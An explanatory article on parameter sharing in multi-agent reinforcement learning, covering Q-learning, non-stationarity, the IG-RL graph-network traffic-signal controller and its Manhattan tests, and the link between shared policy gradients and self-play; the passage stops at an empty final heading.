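# Parameter sharing across related decision processes in multi-agent reinforcement learning

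## Agents, decision processes and shared parameters

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn more numerical reward over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in one environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Parameter sharing is a common technique in this field. It trains one set of neural network weights on the experience of all the agents, and sometimes on experience from many different environments, instead of training a separate network for each agent. The idea goes back to grid-world experiments of the early 1990s, and engineers now apply it to simulated robots, game characters, traffic signals and teams of language models. Sharing parameters uses less memory and computation. It is also reputed to produce policies that work in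 unfamiliar settings and to make training steadier, but these benefits are harder to establish.

### One light learning alone

Two neighbouring traffic lights, A and B, are on the same main road. If only A learns and B runs on a fixed timer, A faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines this process by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). A's state might hold the number of cars waiting on each approach, the colour now showing and the position of B's timer. Its actions are "keep" and "switch". The transition function describes how queues grow and drain, and the reward could be minus the number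 of waiting cars.

B's timer belongs in the state because the Markov property requires that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Real detectors cover only part of the road, so a real light receives only a partial observation of the state. The process is then partially observable, and the agent may need to remember past observations to act well.

A policy maps the agent's observations to an action, or to a probability for each action. Here the policy is a neural network, and its weights, the parameters θ, determine its behaviour. The usual goal is to maximise the expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

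The Q-function connects single actions to that long-run goal. Q(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy it satisfies

```
Q*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′, a′) ]
```

An agent with Q* in hand need only pick the action with the highest value. It does not know T, however, so it estimates Q from experience. After each step it moves its old estimate a little towards a new one that includes the reward it has just received:

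```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
```

This is the Q-learning form of the temporal-difference update, and α is the step size. Suppose light A's stored value for "switch" in some state is −20. It switches, six cars are waiting (r = −6), and the best action in the next state has a value of −15. With γ = 0.9 the new estimate is −6 + 0.9 × (−15) = −19.5, and with α = 0.1 the stored value moves from −20 to −19.95. Q-learning provably converges to Q* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and T and R stay the same throughout.

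With neural networks, the same update adjusts weights instead of table entries, often using past transitions stored in a replay buffer. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's weights directly, making actions that led to high returns more likely. Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value.

### Two lights learning at once

If B also learns, the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each agent has its own actions and reward function, and the next state depends on the joint action through the transition function T(s′ | s, a_A, a_B). The lights may receive one common reward, such as the negative of the number of cars waiting on the main road, or each may receive only its own.

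A single central learner could control both lights. This turns the game back into an ordinary decision process, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two lights with two actions each have four joint actions, and twenty lights have over a million. The simplest alternative is to train independent learners, each with its own network and each treating the other light as part of its environment. Albrecht and colleagues compared the two approaches in a small foraging game in which two agents with six actions each had to collect two items. Each independent learner explored 6 actions per state, while the central learner explored 36. The independent learners learned the task sooner, though both methods reached the same optimal behaviour.

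A well-known weakness of independent learning is that an agent's Q-values can become wrong when another agent's policy changes. Suppose A's detectors show an empty main road and A turns it green. The number of cars that then arrive depends on whether B releases a column of ten towards A. Early in training, B does this one time in five at such moments, so two cars arrive on average. After some learning, B does it four times in five, and the average rises to eight. A's observation and action are the same as before, and so is the road, but the values A learned earlier are now wrong because the transition probabilities behind them depend on B's policy.

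This is non-stationarity. A's correction changes the traffic that reaches B, so B's values become outdated too. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Hari and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting back-and-forth as a "ringing" of information between the learners. A single learner has a milder form of the problem because its update target contains its own changing estimates. With several learners, the environment also appears to change. The amount of harm varies. According to Albrecht and colleagues, an idealised form of independent Q-learning converges in some classes of two-player game but not in others, and independent learners are often competitive with more complex algorithms.

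### Forms of sharing

Without parameter sharing, A and B have separate weights θ_A and θ_B, and the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of agents.

Full sharing sets θ_A = θ_B = θ, so every transition that either light experiences updates the same weights. At run time each light still applies the network to its own observation, so control stays local, and the lights act differently whenever their observations differ. They cannot act differently on the same observation, except by chance if the policy is random. Albrecht and colleagues call agents strongly homogeneous when the best joint policy consists of identical individual policies, and weakly homogeneous when agents could swap policies without changing the outcome. Full sharing suits strongly homogeneous agents. Two agents that should walk to two different landmarks are only weakly homogeneous, and an identical policy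 for both may be wrong.

The usual fix is agent indication, in which the designer adds an identity code to each observation, such as (1, 0) for light A and (0, 1) for light B, so that one network can compute different actions for each. In a recent example, *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all agents train a single Q-network, and a code of this kind allows them to take on different roles. Where agents have observations or actions of different sizes, Terry and colleagues pad the smaller ones to a common length. With padding and identity codes, one network can in principle represent a different policy for every agent, but it may lack the capacity for several distinct strategies. An identity code also ties the policy to the agents present in training, because a newly built light C has no code, whereas a code for the type of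 crossing could be reused for new lights.

Partial sharing lies between full sharing and none, and takes two forms. A designer can divide the agents into groups and give each group its own network. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) motivates this with a team of robots running a restaurant. The cooks don't each need to learn to chop separately, but cooks and waiters have almost nothing in common. Alternatively, the designer can divide the network, so that all agents share some layers and keep others separate, or share the actor but have separate critics. The same choice now arises in training teams of language models. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) supports full, partial and no sharing, and treats the decision as a trade-off between computing resources and specialisation.

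Agents can also share experience without sharing weights. A and B then keep separate networks, but each also learns from the transitions the other has collected. The lights get more data and can still end up with different policies, but each step takes more computation.

### Across agents or across environments

Much of the confusion about parameter sharing arises because the term refers to two operations. Sharing across agents happens within one environment. For example, traffic lights A and B are in the same town and act simultaneously with the same weights, and cars released by one reach the other. Sharing across environments uses the same weights in separate environments. A designer might simulate a hundred towns with different layouts and traffic, put one learning light in each, and train a single policy on all of them. The light in one town cannot affect the queue in another. The hundred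 towns form a family of decision processes, with the same kind of task but different structure.

Sharing parameters across agents and sharing them across environments address different problems. Sharing across agents changes how B's learning affects A, but if the crossings at A and B are identical, it adds no variety of layout, and there is little reason to expect the policy to handle a five-way junction. Sharing across environments adds that variety. With only one learner per town, however, no neighbouring agents are learning, so a good result there is not evidence that sharing solves non-stationarity.

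In real road networks, sharing parameters across agents overlaps with sharing them across decision processes, because the crossings within one town also differ. Each crossing, together with the traffic around it, is a local decision process, so a policy shared by all of them trains on many structures and many interacting agents at once. Some systems combine both kinds of sharing by design, including IG-RL, a traffic-signal controller that uses a graph network. When such a system does well, it takes a further experiment to tell which kind of sharing was responsible.

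### Training, test and overfitting

Reinforcement-learning experiments commonly test a policy in the environment it was trained in. The standard learning curve plots the current policy's return in that environment against training time, so a policy that has only memorised the environment can produce an excellent curve. Measuring generalisation requires a test environment that was not used in training. A specialist is a policy trained only on the test environment, and a generalist is trained on a varied set of environments that excludes it. Running the generalist in the test environment without further training tests zero-shot transfer.

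A traffic policy can overfit in at least three ways. It can overfit to a layout, if the northern approach was always the busy one in training and the weights favour it regardless of the queues. It can overfit to a traffic level, if it learns to switch the lights often on quiet nights, when this does little harm, and does the same at rush hour, when every change loses seconds in which nobody crosses. It can also overfit to its partners. If A has always trained beside the same B, its timing may depend on how that B behaves, and a B from another training run may behave differently.

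Researchers detect overfitting to partners by comparing a policy's performance in self-play, where it is paired with copies of itself, and in cross-play, where it is paired with policies that trained separately. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) note in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that many papers also use "self-play" more loosely, for agents that merely run the same learning algorithm. Full parameter sharing across agents automatically produces self-play in the narrower sense, because each agent trains only with partners that use its own weights. Such sharing might therefore make a policy more dependent on familiar partners, even while it helps in other respects.

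### From hunters to deep networks

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared independent and cooperating Q-learners in a game in which hunters chase randomly moving prey on a grid. In one experiment, two hunters used and updated a single policy, which therefore received two updates per step instead of one. They learned much faster than two independent hunters, but both pairs reached the same level of skill. Either hunter could catch the prey alone in this task, so the result is weak evidence about agents that depend on each other. Tan restricted shared policies to agents of the same kind.

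Two papers extended parameter sharing to deep networks in 2017. One, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer, 2017), compares a shared policy with a central controller and separately trained agents. In the shared scheme, all agents act with the same current weights, and the algorithm pools their trajectories into a single update of the policy. Each agent's observation includes its index, which Terry and colleagues regard as the first use of agent indication. On a pursuit task, the method scaled to 200 pursuers, with at least 16 needed for each capture.

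Gupta and colleagues also found that the shared-parameter versions that learned from a replay buffer did worse. They suspected non-stationarity, since stored experience goes out of date as the other agents change. They did not test this explanation, but it suggests they did not think sharing had removed the problem. Shared policies trained with a few agents also often failed when more were present. In a task where two-legged walkers carry a package together, training on teams of 2 to 10 walkers gave better results than training on one fixed team size, although the varied training also used more episodes.

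Chu and Ye (2017), in *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, started from MADDPG, an actor-critic method that gives every agent its own actor and a critic that receives all agents' observations and actions. MADDPG's parameter count grows with the square of the number of agents. They tried a shared actor and critic, a shared actor with separate critics, and a shared actor with a critic that splits into one output per agent. They claimed that, for N agents, sharing gives nearly N times faster learning, more diverse training data and nearly N times less memory use. In their tests on the package-carrying task, where rewards differ between agents, the shared actor with separate critics scored about as well as MADDPG, while the fully shared version did poorly.

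### The two claims

Recent papers often treat the benefits of parameter sharing as settled. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes a search system that runs five roles on one language model, and justifies the design by faster convergence, steadier training and generalisation across the roles. Terry and colleagues argue from a theoretical model that sharing is the most centralised way to learn and therefore reduces non-stationarity the most. *MARL-GPT* (2026) is more guarded, noting that sharing cuts the parameter count and helps knowledge transfer but may limit diversity where agents need specialised behaviour. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), five game characters share a policy to address non-stationarity, while training against a rotating set of opponents is meant to help the policy generalise.

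That separation suggests how to test the claims. A test of generalisation would check whether a shared policy works in settings it was not trained on and, if it does, whether the shared weights or the varied training data are responsible. A test of non-stationarity would check whether A's problem changes less when a single update changes both lights' policies, or changes just as much but at the same time as A's own policy.

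## A graph network that controls intersections of any shape

Traffic signals are a hard test of both claims, because a city's intersections differ in shape and send cars to one another. In *IG-RL*, Devailly, Larocque and Charlin (2020) trained one small network on randomly generated towns, then used it to control the 3,971 traffic signals of Manhattan with no further training. IG-RL stands for inductive graph reinforcement learning, where "inductive" means that the learned weights also apply to road networks absent from training.

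An ordinary neural network takes a list of numbers of fixed length, but a T-junction and a crossing of two six-lane avenues produce lists of different lengths, and the number of cars on them keeps changing. Earlier controllers summarised the traffic before passing it to the network, for example as one queue length per lane, or described only a fixed number of vehicles in detail. IG-RL keeps the detail by using a graph network, which can take inputs of different sizes.

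### One decision process per crossing

*IG-RL* treats the control of all traffic signals as a family of decision processes, one for each intersection. The state of each process includes connectivity, which describes the open paths through the intersection, and demand, which describes the cars on the lanes leading in and out. Each process is only partially observable because its state leaves out the rest of the city.

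Each intersection has a fixed cycle of phases. A phase is one setting of all its lights, which opens some paths and closes others, and the generated intersections had 5.5 phases on average. Once a second, the agent chooses whether to prolong the current phase or move to the next one. Because the agent always has these two actions, the network's output is the same size for every intersection, however many phases its cycle has. However, the agent cannot jump directly to any phase, so it may have to pass through phases that serve empty approaches.

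Safety rules also fix each yellow phase at exactly five seconds and require every other phase to last at least five. If the agent chooses "switch" too early, the simulator ignores it. The stored transition would then pair "switch" with the consequences of staying put, which would mislead Q-learning, so the researchers overwrite the stored action with what the lights actually did. When they compute the learning target, they also consider only the actions that the rules allowed at that moment.

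The reward for crossing j is the negative of its queue:

```
r_j = − Σ_(i ∈ L_j) q_i
```

Here L_j is the set of lanes leading into the crossing and q_i is the number of cars stopped on lane i within 50 metres of it. With three cars stopped on one approach and four on another, the reward is −7. The researchers chose this measure because it responds quickly to what the light does, which makes it easier to tell which action deserves credit. The reward is also strictly local, so light A is rewarded for clearing its queue but not penalized when the cars it releases join B's queue. Each crossing is therefore an independent learner, except that all crossings use and update the same Q-function.

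### The road as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a graph convolutional network, each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours using learned weights (Devailly, 2022, *Three Essays on Inductive Graph Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Traffic Signal Control*, a doctoral thesis whose first chapter is the IG-RL paper). This gives each node an embedding, a short vector of numbers that summarises the node and its surroundings. IG-RL has four types of node, each with its own starting features.

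| Node | What it represents | Starting features |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The signals of one crossing | Seconds since the last switch |
| Connection | A permitted path from an entry lane to an exit lane | Whether it is open; whether it has priority; how many switches until it opens; whether it will then have priority |
| Lane | One lane of road | Length; where sensors report only by lane, also the number of cars and their average speed |
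| Vehicle | One car | Speed; position along the lane |

Edges follow the physical layout. A controller has edges to the connections it can open, a connection has edges to its entry lane and its exit lane, and a lane has edges to the vehicles currently on it. Information flows both ways along each edge, and each direction counts as a separate edge type. Every node also has an edge to itself, so that it keeps its own information. This gives twelve edge types in the full version, IG-RL-V, which has a node for every vehicle. A lighter version, IG-RL-L, has no vehicle nodes, relies on lane sensors instead, and has nine edge types.

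At each layer l, every node i computes a new embedding from those of its neighbours:

```
n_i^(l) = f( Σ_(r ∈ R) Σ_(j ∈ N_r(i)) W_(l,r) · n_j^(l−1) )
```

R is the set of edge types, and N_r(i) is the set of nodes joined to i by an edge of type r. The matrix W_(l,r) holds the learned weights for edge type r at layer l, and f is a fixed non-linear function. All edges of one type share this matrix, so the network applies the same weights to a car on a lane in one town as to a car on a lane in another.

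Many graph networks divide each sum by the number of neighbours to get an average. IG-RL leaves this out because early trials went better without it. A likely reason is that a sum reflects the length of a queue better than an average does. If three cars queue at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 of the way along a lane, each has speed 0, so their feature vectors add up to (0, 2.70). A fourth car at 0.80 raises the sum to (0, 3.50), but it would only change the average from (0, 0.90) to (0, 0.875).

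### One update, step by step

Suppose those three cars are waiting on an entry lane of light A, which runs the version with vehicle nodes. Information about them passes through three layers to reach the controller.

1. In the first layer, the vehicle-to-lane matrix, with 32 rows and 2 columns, turns each car's two features into 32 numbers. The lane adds up these messages, together with those from its own features and from its connections, and applies f.
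2. In the second layer, each connection receives the embeddings of its entry lane and its exit lane. These pass through different matrices, which is useful because a queue on the entry lane is a reason to open the path and a queue on the exit lane is a reason to keep it shut.
3. In the third layer, the controller adds up the messages from all its connections, and its embedding now depends on every car on the lanes into and out of the crossing.
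4. A final layer, also shared by all controllers, maps the controller's 32 numbers to two Q-values, one for each action.

If the Q-values are −52 for "keep" and −48 for "switch", the light switches. One second later, seven cars are standing in A's queues, so the reward is −7. The simulator's record of this step goes into the replay buffer.

When training later draws this step from the buffer, a slightly older copy of the network estimates the value of the next state. The researchers refresh this copy every 100 updates so that the target does not shift each time the weights change. If the copy gives −45, with a discount factor of 0.9, the target is −7 + 0.9 × (−45) = −47.5. The network predicted −48, so the error is 0.5, and training propagates it back through the four steps to every matrix involved.

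Sharing enters at this point. If L is the loss, the squared error that training reduces, the gradient for one shared matrix W is

```
∂L/∂W = Σ_k g_k · x_kᵀ
```

where k runs over every edge on which the network used W, x_k is the embedding that went in, and g_k is the error signal that came back. The three waiting cars contribute three terms. So do the cars at every other crossing in the batch, and a batch consists of 16 road networks. With two to six crossings in each, that makes 32 to 96 controllers whose experience one update combines. If A's experience calls for a higher weight and B's for a lower one, the sum is a compromise.

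### Why the weights fit every crossing

The size of each matrix depends only on the lengths of the vectors at the two ends of an edge. Adding a lane to a crossing adds terms to the sums but leaves the matrices unchanged. The same is true when a car arrives or when the town grows from six crossings to several thousand. The order of the terms does not matter and no feature encodes a compass direction, so the network cannot learn weights specific to the northern approach. This rules out one kind of overfitting to a layout.

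Padding the list of actions is simpler but lacks this property because "phase 2" at one junction need not mean anything like "phase 2" at another, as Braun (2026) points out in *A Graph-Based Control Interface for Traffic Signals on Heterogeneous Road Networks*. IG-RL avoids the problem with its two universal actions. It needs no identity code because a crossing's surroundings distinguish it from others, and a new light C needs only a graph of its own lanes and connections. The drawback, as usual with full sharing, is that crossings with identical surroundings receive identical Q-values.

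A network that can run on any graph may still control traffic badly on graphs unlike those it was trained on. Braun trained a different graph controller, which can also run on any graph, on grids where every junction had signals. It ran without modification after he removed half or three quarters of the signals, but its results got worse relative to a simple rule that compares the queues before and after each junction.

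### Counting the parameters

The network that controlled Manhattan's intersections, the lane version, has 11,076 parameters. Its second layer has a 32 × 32 weight matrix for each of nine edge types, or 9,216 weights in total. The remaining 1,860 parameters are in the first layer, which takes only a few raw features as input, and in the final mapping to Q-values. The vehicle version is larger, with 24,576 weights in its second and third layers alone.

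The separate baseline learners used fully connected networks with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Without the input and output layers, each network has 256 × 128 + 128 × 64 = 40,960 weights and 192 biases, for a total of 41,152 parameters. Giving each of Manhattan's 3,971 signals its own network would therefore take at least 41,152 × 3,971, or about 163 million, parameters, roughly 14,750 times as many as the shared network has.

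Sharing accounts for most of that ratio, since one fully connected network shared by every signal would cut the parameter count by a factor of 3,971. The remaining factor of 3.7 comes from the graph design, which uses smaller layers. Having fewer parameters reduces memory use and the amount of training, but at run time the network still has to compute an output for every intersection each second. In the vehicle version, the computation also grows with the number of cars, while in the lane version it does not. Even so, Devailly reports that consumer-grade processors were enough for training and that one consumer graphics card can control thousands of signals.

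### Training on invented towns

The training data came from SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each car individually. A generator created random towns with two to six intersections, roads 100 to 200 metres long, one to four lanes per road and varied connections between them. Trips could begin and end anywhere in a town. The route probabilities changed every two minutes so that no approach stayed the busiest for long.

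Each training run used 30 parallel simulations, each lasting 30,000 seconds. The researchers split each simulation into 500-second episodes because an untrained controller soon causes a jam from which the town rarely recovers, so long episodes would consist mostly of gridlock. One run therefore contains 1,800 episodes, or 250 hours of simulated traffic.

To make the agent explore, the researchers add random noise to the weights of the network's final layer, which changes the agent's behaviour in a consistent way over many seconds. In their early trials, this led to faster training and better controllers than occasional random actions did.

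IG-RL was trained both as a specialist and as a generalist. Both versions had the same architecture and shared weights across intersections, so any difference between them must come from the training data.

### The test on generated towns

The first experiment compared these controllers with a fixed timer, a greedy rule and separate learners. The greedy rule moves to the next phase whenever the incoming lanes hold more stopped cars than moving ones. The separate learners used one neural network per crossing and, like the specialist, trained on the test road network. Tests lasted over an hour, far longer than a training episode, and used either default traffic or twice as much. The researchers measured delay by comparing each car's speed with the highest speed it could legally reach. A stationary car adds 1 to the total each second, and a car at half that speed adds 0.5.

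IG-RL produced less delay than all the baselines. In default traffic, the generalist and the specialist performed about equally well, even though only the specialist had trained on the test network. In doubled traffic, which neither had seen in training, the generalist did better. Training on the test network apparently gave little advantage, while training on varied networks helped with unfamiliar traffic. This is the paper's most informative result about generalisation, because the two controllers differ only in the networks they trained on.

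It also fits evidence from a single simulated intersection. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained on several patterns of origins and destinations kept outperforming a well-tuned conventional system, even when the test demand was very unlike anything in training. With only one signal, there are no other agents to share parameters with, so the robustness must have come from the variety of the training data.

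The researchers repeated the whole experiment five times, each time with new road networks, traffic, starting weights and exploration noise. They compared controllers trip by trip with paired significance tests, which treat every trip as a separate observation. But all trips in one repeat depend on the same trained network and the same streets, so the number of independent trials is closer to five than to the number of cars.

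The comparison with separate learners is harder to interpret. Those learners shared no weights, but they also received a less detailed description of the traffic and used fully connected layers instead of a graph network. Any of these differences could explain their worse results. A clean test would give every crossing its own copy of the graph network and train the copies separately, but the paper doesn't include one.

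A later study, *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (Shi, Devailly and colleagues, 2023), shows how weak this baseline can be. The researchers retrained IG-RL and tested it on a generated network outside its training set, using 30 different sets of trips at normal traffic and at double that level. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated seconds, divided by 100, and lower is better.

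| Controller | Delay, normal | Delay, doubled | Travel time, normal | Travel time, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | 789 | 4,059 | 1,182 | 13,902 |
| Greedy rule | 380 | 6,201 | 670 | 15,151 |
| Separate learners | 1,258 | 5,258 | 1,242 | 14,113 |
| IG-RL, lane version | 312 | 2,999 | 517 | 6,093 |
| IG-RL, vehicle version | 288 | 2,963 | 501 | 6,051 |

The vehicle version had 24% less delay than the greedy rule in normal traffic. In doubled traffic the greedy rule was the worst method, and IG-RL had 27% less delay than the fixed timer, the next-best method. The separate learners did worse than the fixed timer at both traffic levels and on both measures. They had probably not learned the task, so the large gap between them and IG-RL is weak evidence of what sharing adds to a competent learner. IG-RL's lead over the simple rules is better evidence that the system as a whole works,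 though the lane version had slightly longer queues than the greedy rule in normal traffic.

Giving each car its own node reduced delay by about 8% in normal traffic but only 1% in doubled traffic, which suggests that ordinary lane sensors would capture most of the benefit when the roads are full.

### Manhattan

In the second experiment, a generalist trained on the small invented towns, none with more than six signals, controlled Manhattan's 3,971 signals in simulation. IG-RL had less delay than the fixed timer and the greedy rule, and at the time this was by far the largest test of a learned traffic controller. The experiment did not include separate learners because training a network for each signal would have taken too much computation.

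Each decision depends only on the traffic around one crossing, so Manhattan amounts to 3,971 small problems and the larger scale matters less than it would if the network had to control the city as a whole. The test checks whether real crossings, some with complicated layouts, are similar enough to the generated ones. A whole city does add the difficulty that queues can back up from one crossing into the next and spread, but this seldom happens in light traffic, which the experiment used.

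IG-RL did less well in heavier traffic. In *Model-based graph reinforcement learning for inductive traffic signal control*, Devailly, Larocque and Charlin (2022) simulated Manhattan again, this time with tens of thousands of vehicles, as part of a test of MuJAM, a successor to IG-RL that plans ahead. They let the fixed timer run the signals for half an hour until the streets were dense, then handed over to each controller in turn and measured the next hour, during which the density kept rising. IG-RL beat the fixed timer over the hour, but after a time it fell behind the greedy rule. The researchers suspect that the traffic had become too different from anything in training. The street map was real, but the routes were generated rather than taken from observed journeys in Manhattan.

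Later controllers kept IG-RL's main ingredients. *TransferLight* (2024), for example, also combines a graph network, varied training networks and a single shared policy.

### Neighbours that learn

The crossings in a generated town affect one another, so IG-RL's learners face non-stationarity. The researchers hypothesised that varied training limits it, because the behaviour of any particular neighbour averages out over many towns. They did not test this. No experiment measured how much a light's transition probabilities shifted as its neighbours learned, or compared that shift with and without sharing. The lower delay could come from steadier training, more varied data or the graph network itself, and the experiments cannot separate these causes.

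## What a shared update does to non-stationarity

When lights A and B share weights, each update changes both at once. B's learning still disturbs A, but B's changes are now linked to A's. This link prevents one kind of instability but not another.

### An agent's own changes and its neighbours'

Maisonhaute and colleagues describe non-stationarity as a "moving target problem" that gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies. The target can move even for an agent that has stopped learning (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025).

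Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, separate the change that comes from an agent's own update from the change that comes from everyone else's. Suppose that a column of cars gets stuck at A whenever B releases the column and A shows red. Before an update, B releases the column with probability 0.2 and A shows red with probability 0.5, so the column gets stuck with probability 0.1. After the update the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.25, and the column gets stuck with probability 0.2. The increase of 0.1 has two parts:

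```
A's own part:  (0.25 − 0.5) × 0.2   = −0.05
B's part:       0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2)  = +0.15
total                               = +0.10
```

A's update on its own would have made things better, and B's update more than cancelled the gain. Sun and colleagues call A's part endogenous and B's part exogenous. In general, if π is an old policy and π′ a new one, the split rests on the identity

```
π′_A π′_B − π_A π_B = (π′_A − π_A) π_B + π′_A (π′_B − π_B)
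```

Multiplying each term by the transition function and summing over actions gives the two parts of the shift. With more agents, the exogenous part splits into one piece for each other agent. The split depends on the order in which the policies change. If B changes before A, B's part is +0.30 and A's is −0.20, but the total is still +0.10.

The standard guarantee for single-agent policy optimisation, that a sufficiently small update will not reduce the return, covers only endogenous change. It assumes that a given action in a given state always leads to the same distribution of next states, which is not true under exogenous change.

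Under parameter sharing, both new policies come from the same new weights θ + Δθ. For a small update, the change in B's behaviour is approximately

```
π_(θ+Δθ)(a_B | o_B) − π_θ(a_B | o_B) ≈ ∇π_θ(a_B | o_B) · Δθ
```

where o_B is what B observes. This is zero only if the update happens to leave B's behaviour unchanged in B's situation, and sharing gives no reason to expect that. With separate networks the formula would contain Δθ_B, a quantity that A's learner never sees. With a shared network it contains the same Δθ that changes A. The exogenous shift is still there, but the agent's own update now determines it. The two lights need not change in the same direction, because they observe different things, and one update can make A switch more often and B less often.

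Sun and colleagues' experiments support this. They analyse IPPO and MAPPO, two multi-agent versions of proximal policy optimisation, a method that limits how far each update can move a policy. Although all agents share one actor and one critic in both, the researchers found that they still had to control the exogenous shift, which they did by limiting the updates of all agents together. On battle maps from the game StarCraft, the change in action probabilities, summed over all agents, grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. For example, if an update changes each agent's policy by 0.05 on their measure, the total is 0.25 for a team of 5 and 1.35 for a team of 27.

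Measuring each agent's effect on every other agent quickly becomes computationally demanding as the number of agents grows. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) therefore groups the agents and bounds how far a policy change in one group can shift the objectives of agents outside it.

In principle, a shared learner could predict the exogenous shift, since it has access to Δθ. The LOLA method is designed to anticipate a partner's learning by differentiating through the partner's next update. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Paranoia* that this requires access to the partner's weights and learning rule. A learner that shares its weights with its partner has both, but ordinary parameter sharing doesn't use them to anticipate the partner's update, as the gradient shows.

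### The shared gradient is self-play

Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, worked out exactly what the usual shared update improves. Their n agents may differ in type, and the shared policy receives each agent's type as part of its input. Let V_i(π₁, π₂) be the expected return of agent i when it follows policy π₁ and all the others follow π₂.

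A policy-gradient method runs all agents on the current policy π_θ and computes, from the experience of agent i,

```
g_i = E[ Σ_t ∇_θ ln π_θ(a_t | o_t) · (agent i's discounted reward from time t on) ]
```

where a_t and o_t are agent i's own actions and observations. The other agents influence the rewards, but no term in the sum describes how their actions would change if θ changed. So g_i is the slope of V_i with respect to its first argument alone, with the second held at π_θ. The shared update averages these slopes over all agents:

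```
g = (1/n) Σ_i g_i = ∇₁ V̂(π_θ, π_θ),   where  V̂(π₁, π₂) = (1/n) Σ_i V_i(π₁, π₂)
```

Here ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to the weights of the first policy. V̂ is the expected return of an agent chosen at random, which follows π₁ while the rest follow π₂. One shared update is therefore equivalent, on average, to three steps:

1. Put every agent on the current policy.
2. Choose one agent at random and adjust its policy to raise its own return, while all the others stay as they are.
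3. Give the adjusted policy to everyone.

Training with a shared update is self-play. Using all n agents' experience instead of one random agent's makes the gradient estimate less noisy but does not change the gradient being estimated.

The derivation also identifies what the update leaves out. When everyone adopts the new weights, the average return changes at the rate

```
d/dθ V̂(π_θ, π_θ) = ∇₁V̂ + ∇₂V̂
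```

The shared gradient omits ∇₂V̂, the effect on an agent of the other agents adopting the update. Like separate learning, shared learning therefore does not account for the other agents' next update, even though they are about to make the same change to their weights.

The omission is harmless when all agents receive the same reward. Each agent's slope then measures the effect of its own actions on the team's return, so the slopes add up to the full derivative and their average is that derivative divided by n. Shared learning becomes ordinary gradient ascent on one function. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2022) proves that any local optimum among identical policies is a Nash equilibrium. No agent can do better by deviating alone, though several agents sometimes can by deviating together in different ways. Separate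 learners with a common reward also climb a single function, so this stability comes from the common reward rather than from parameter sharing.

Many systems, including IG-RL, give each agent its own reward, so the omitted term matters for them. Vadori and colleagues' result covers plain policy gradients. IG-RL uses Q-learning, but its learning target also treats the neighbouring lights as part of the environment.

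### Where self-play settles

Vadori and colleagues define a shared equilibrium as a policy π such that, when everyone follows π, no alternative policy would raise the expected return of a randomly chosen agent that switched to it alone. They compare this to two people who each submit a chess program before a coin toss decides who plays white. A good program must play both colours well, just as a shared policy must perform well for every type of agent.

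If the policy can distinguish the types, it can change to benefit one type without affecting the others, so no agent has a reason to deviate from a shared equilibrium. Otherwise, one agent's gain may cancel another's loss in the average, and individual agents can still gain by deviating from the equilibrium.

Self-play reaches a shared equilibrium under a condition that Vadori and colleagues call extended transitivity. The condition requires a bounded score T, which they interpret as skill, such that whenever switching from policy x to policy y gains an agent more than some amount ε against opponents that still play x, the score of y exceeds that of x by at least a fixed amount δ. Chess-like games, where some strategies are better than others overall, come close to meeting this condition. Rock-paper-scissors does not, because paper improves on rock, scissors on paper and rock on scissors,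 and no score can increase at every step of a cycle.

In the proof, each round of self-play that gains more than ε raises the score T by at least δ. Since T is bounded, there can be only finitely many such rounds. If T lies between 0 and 1 and δ is 0.01, there are at most 100. When no policy offers a gain above ε, the current policy is by definition an equilibrium to within ε. *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (2022) restates the result and uses it to connect policy sharing with potential games, in which one function tracks every agent's incentives.

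The guarantee is weaker for neural networks. It assumes that training continues as long as any better policy exists, but a gradient method searches only near the current weights. Training can therefore stop at a policy that no small change improves, even when a very different policy would gain far more than ε.

A shared policy also fails to cope with some kinds of drift. Vadori and colleagues trained 5 to 10 simulated merchants on one policy while another algorithm adjusted the mix of merchant types to match target data. When one such algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, changed the mix about every ten training iterations, the policy could not keep up, and in some cases the merchants stopped trading. They settled on a change every hundred iterations. This drift came from outside the group, so sharing weights could not tie it to the merchants' own updates.

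### A worked illustration

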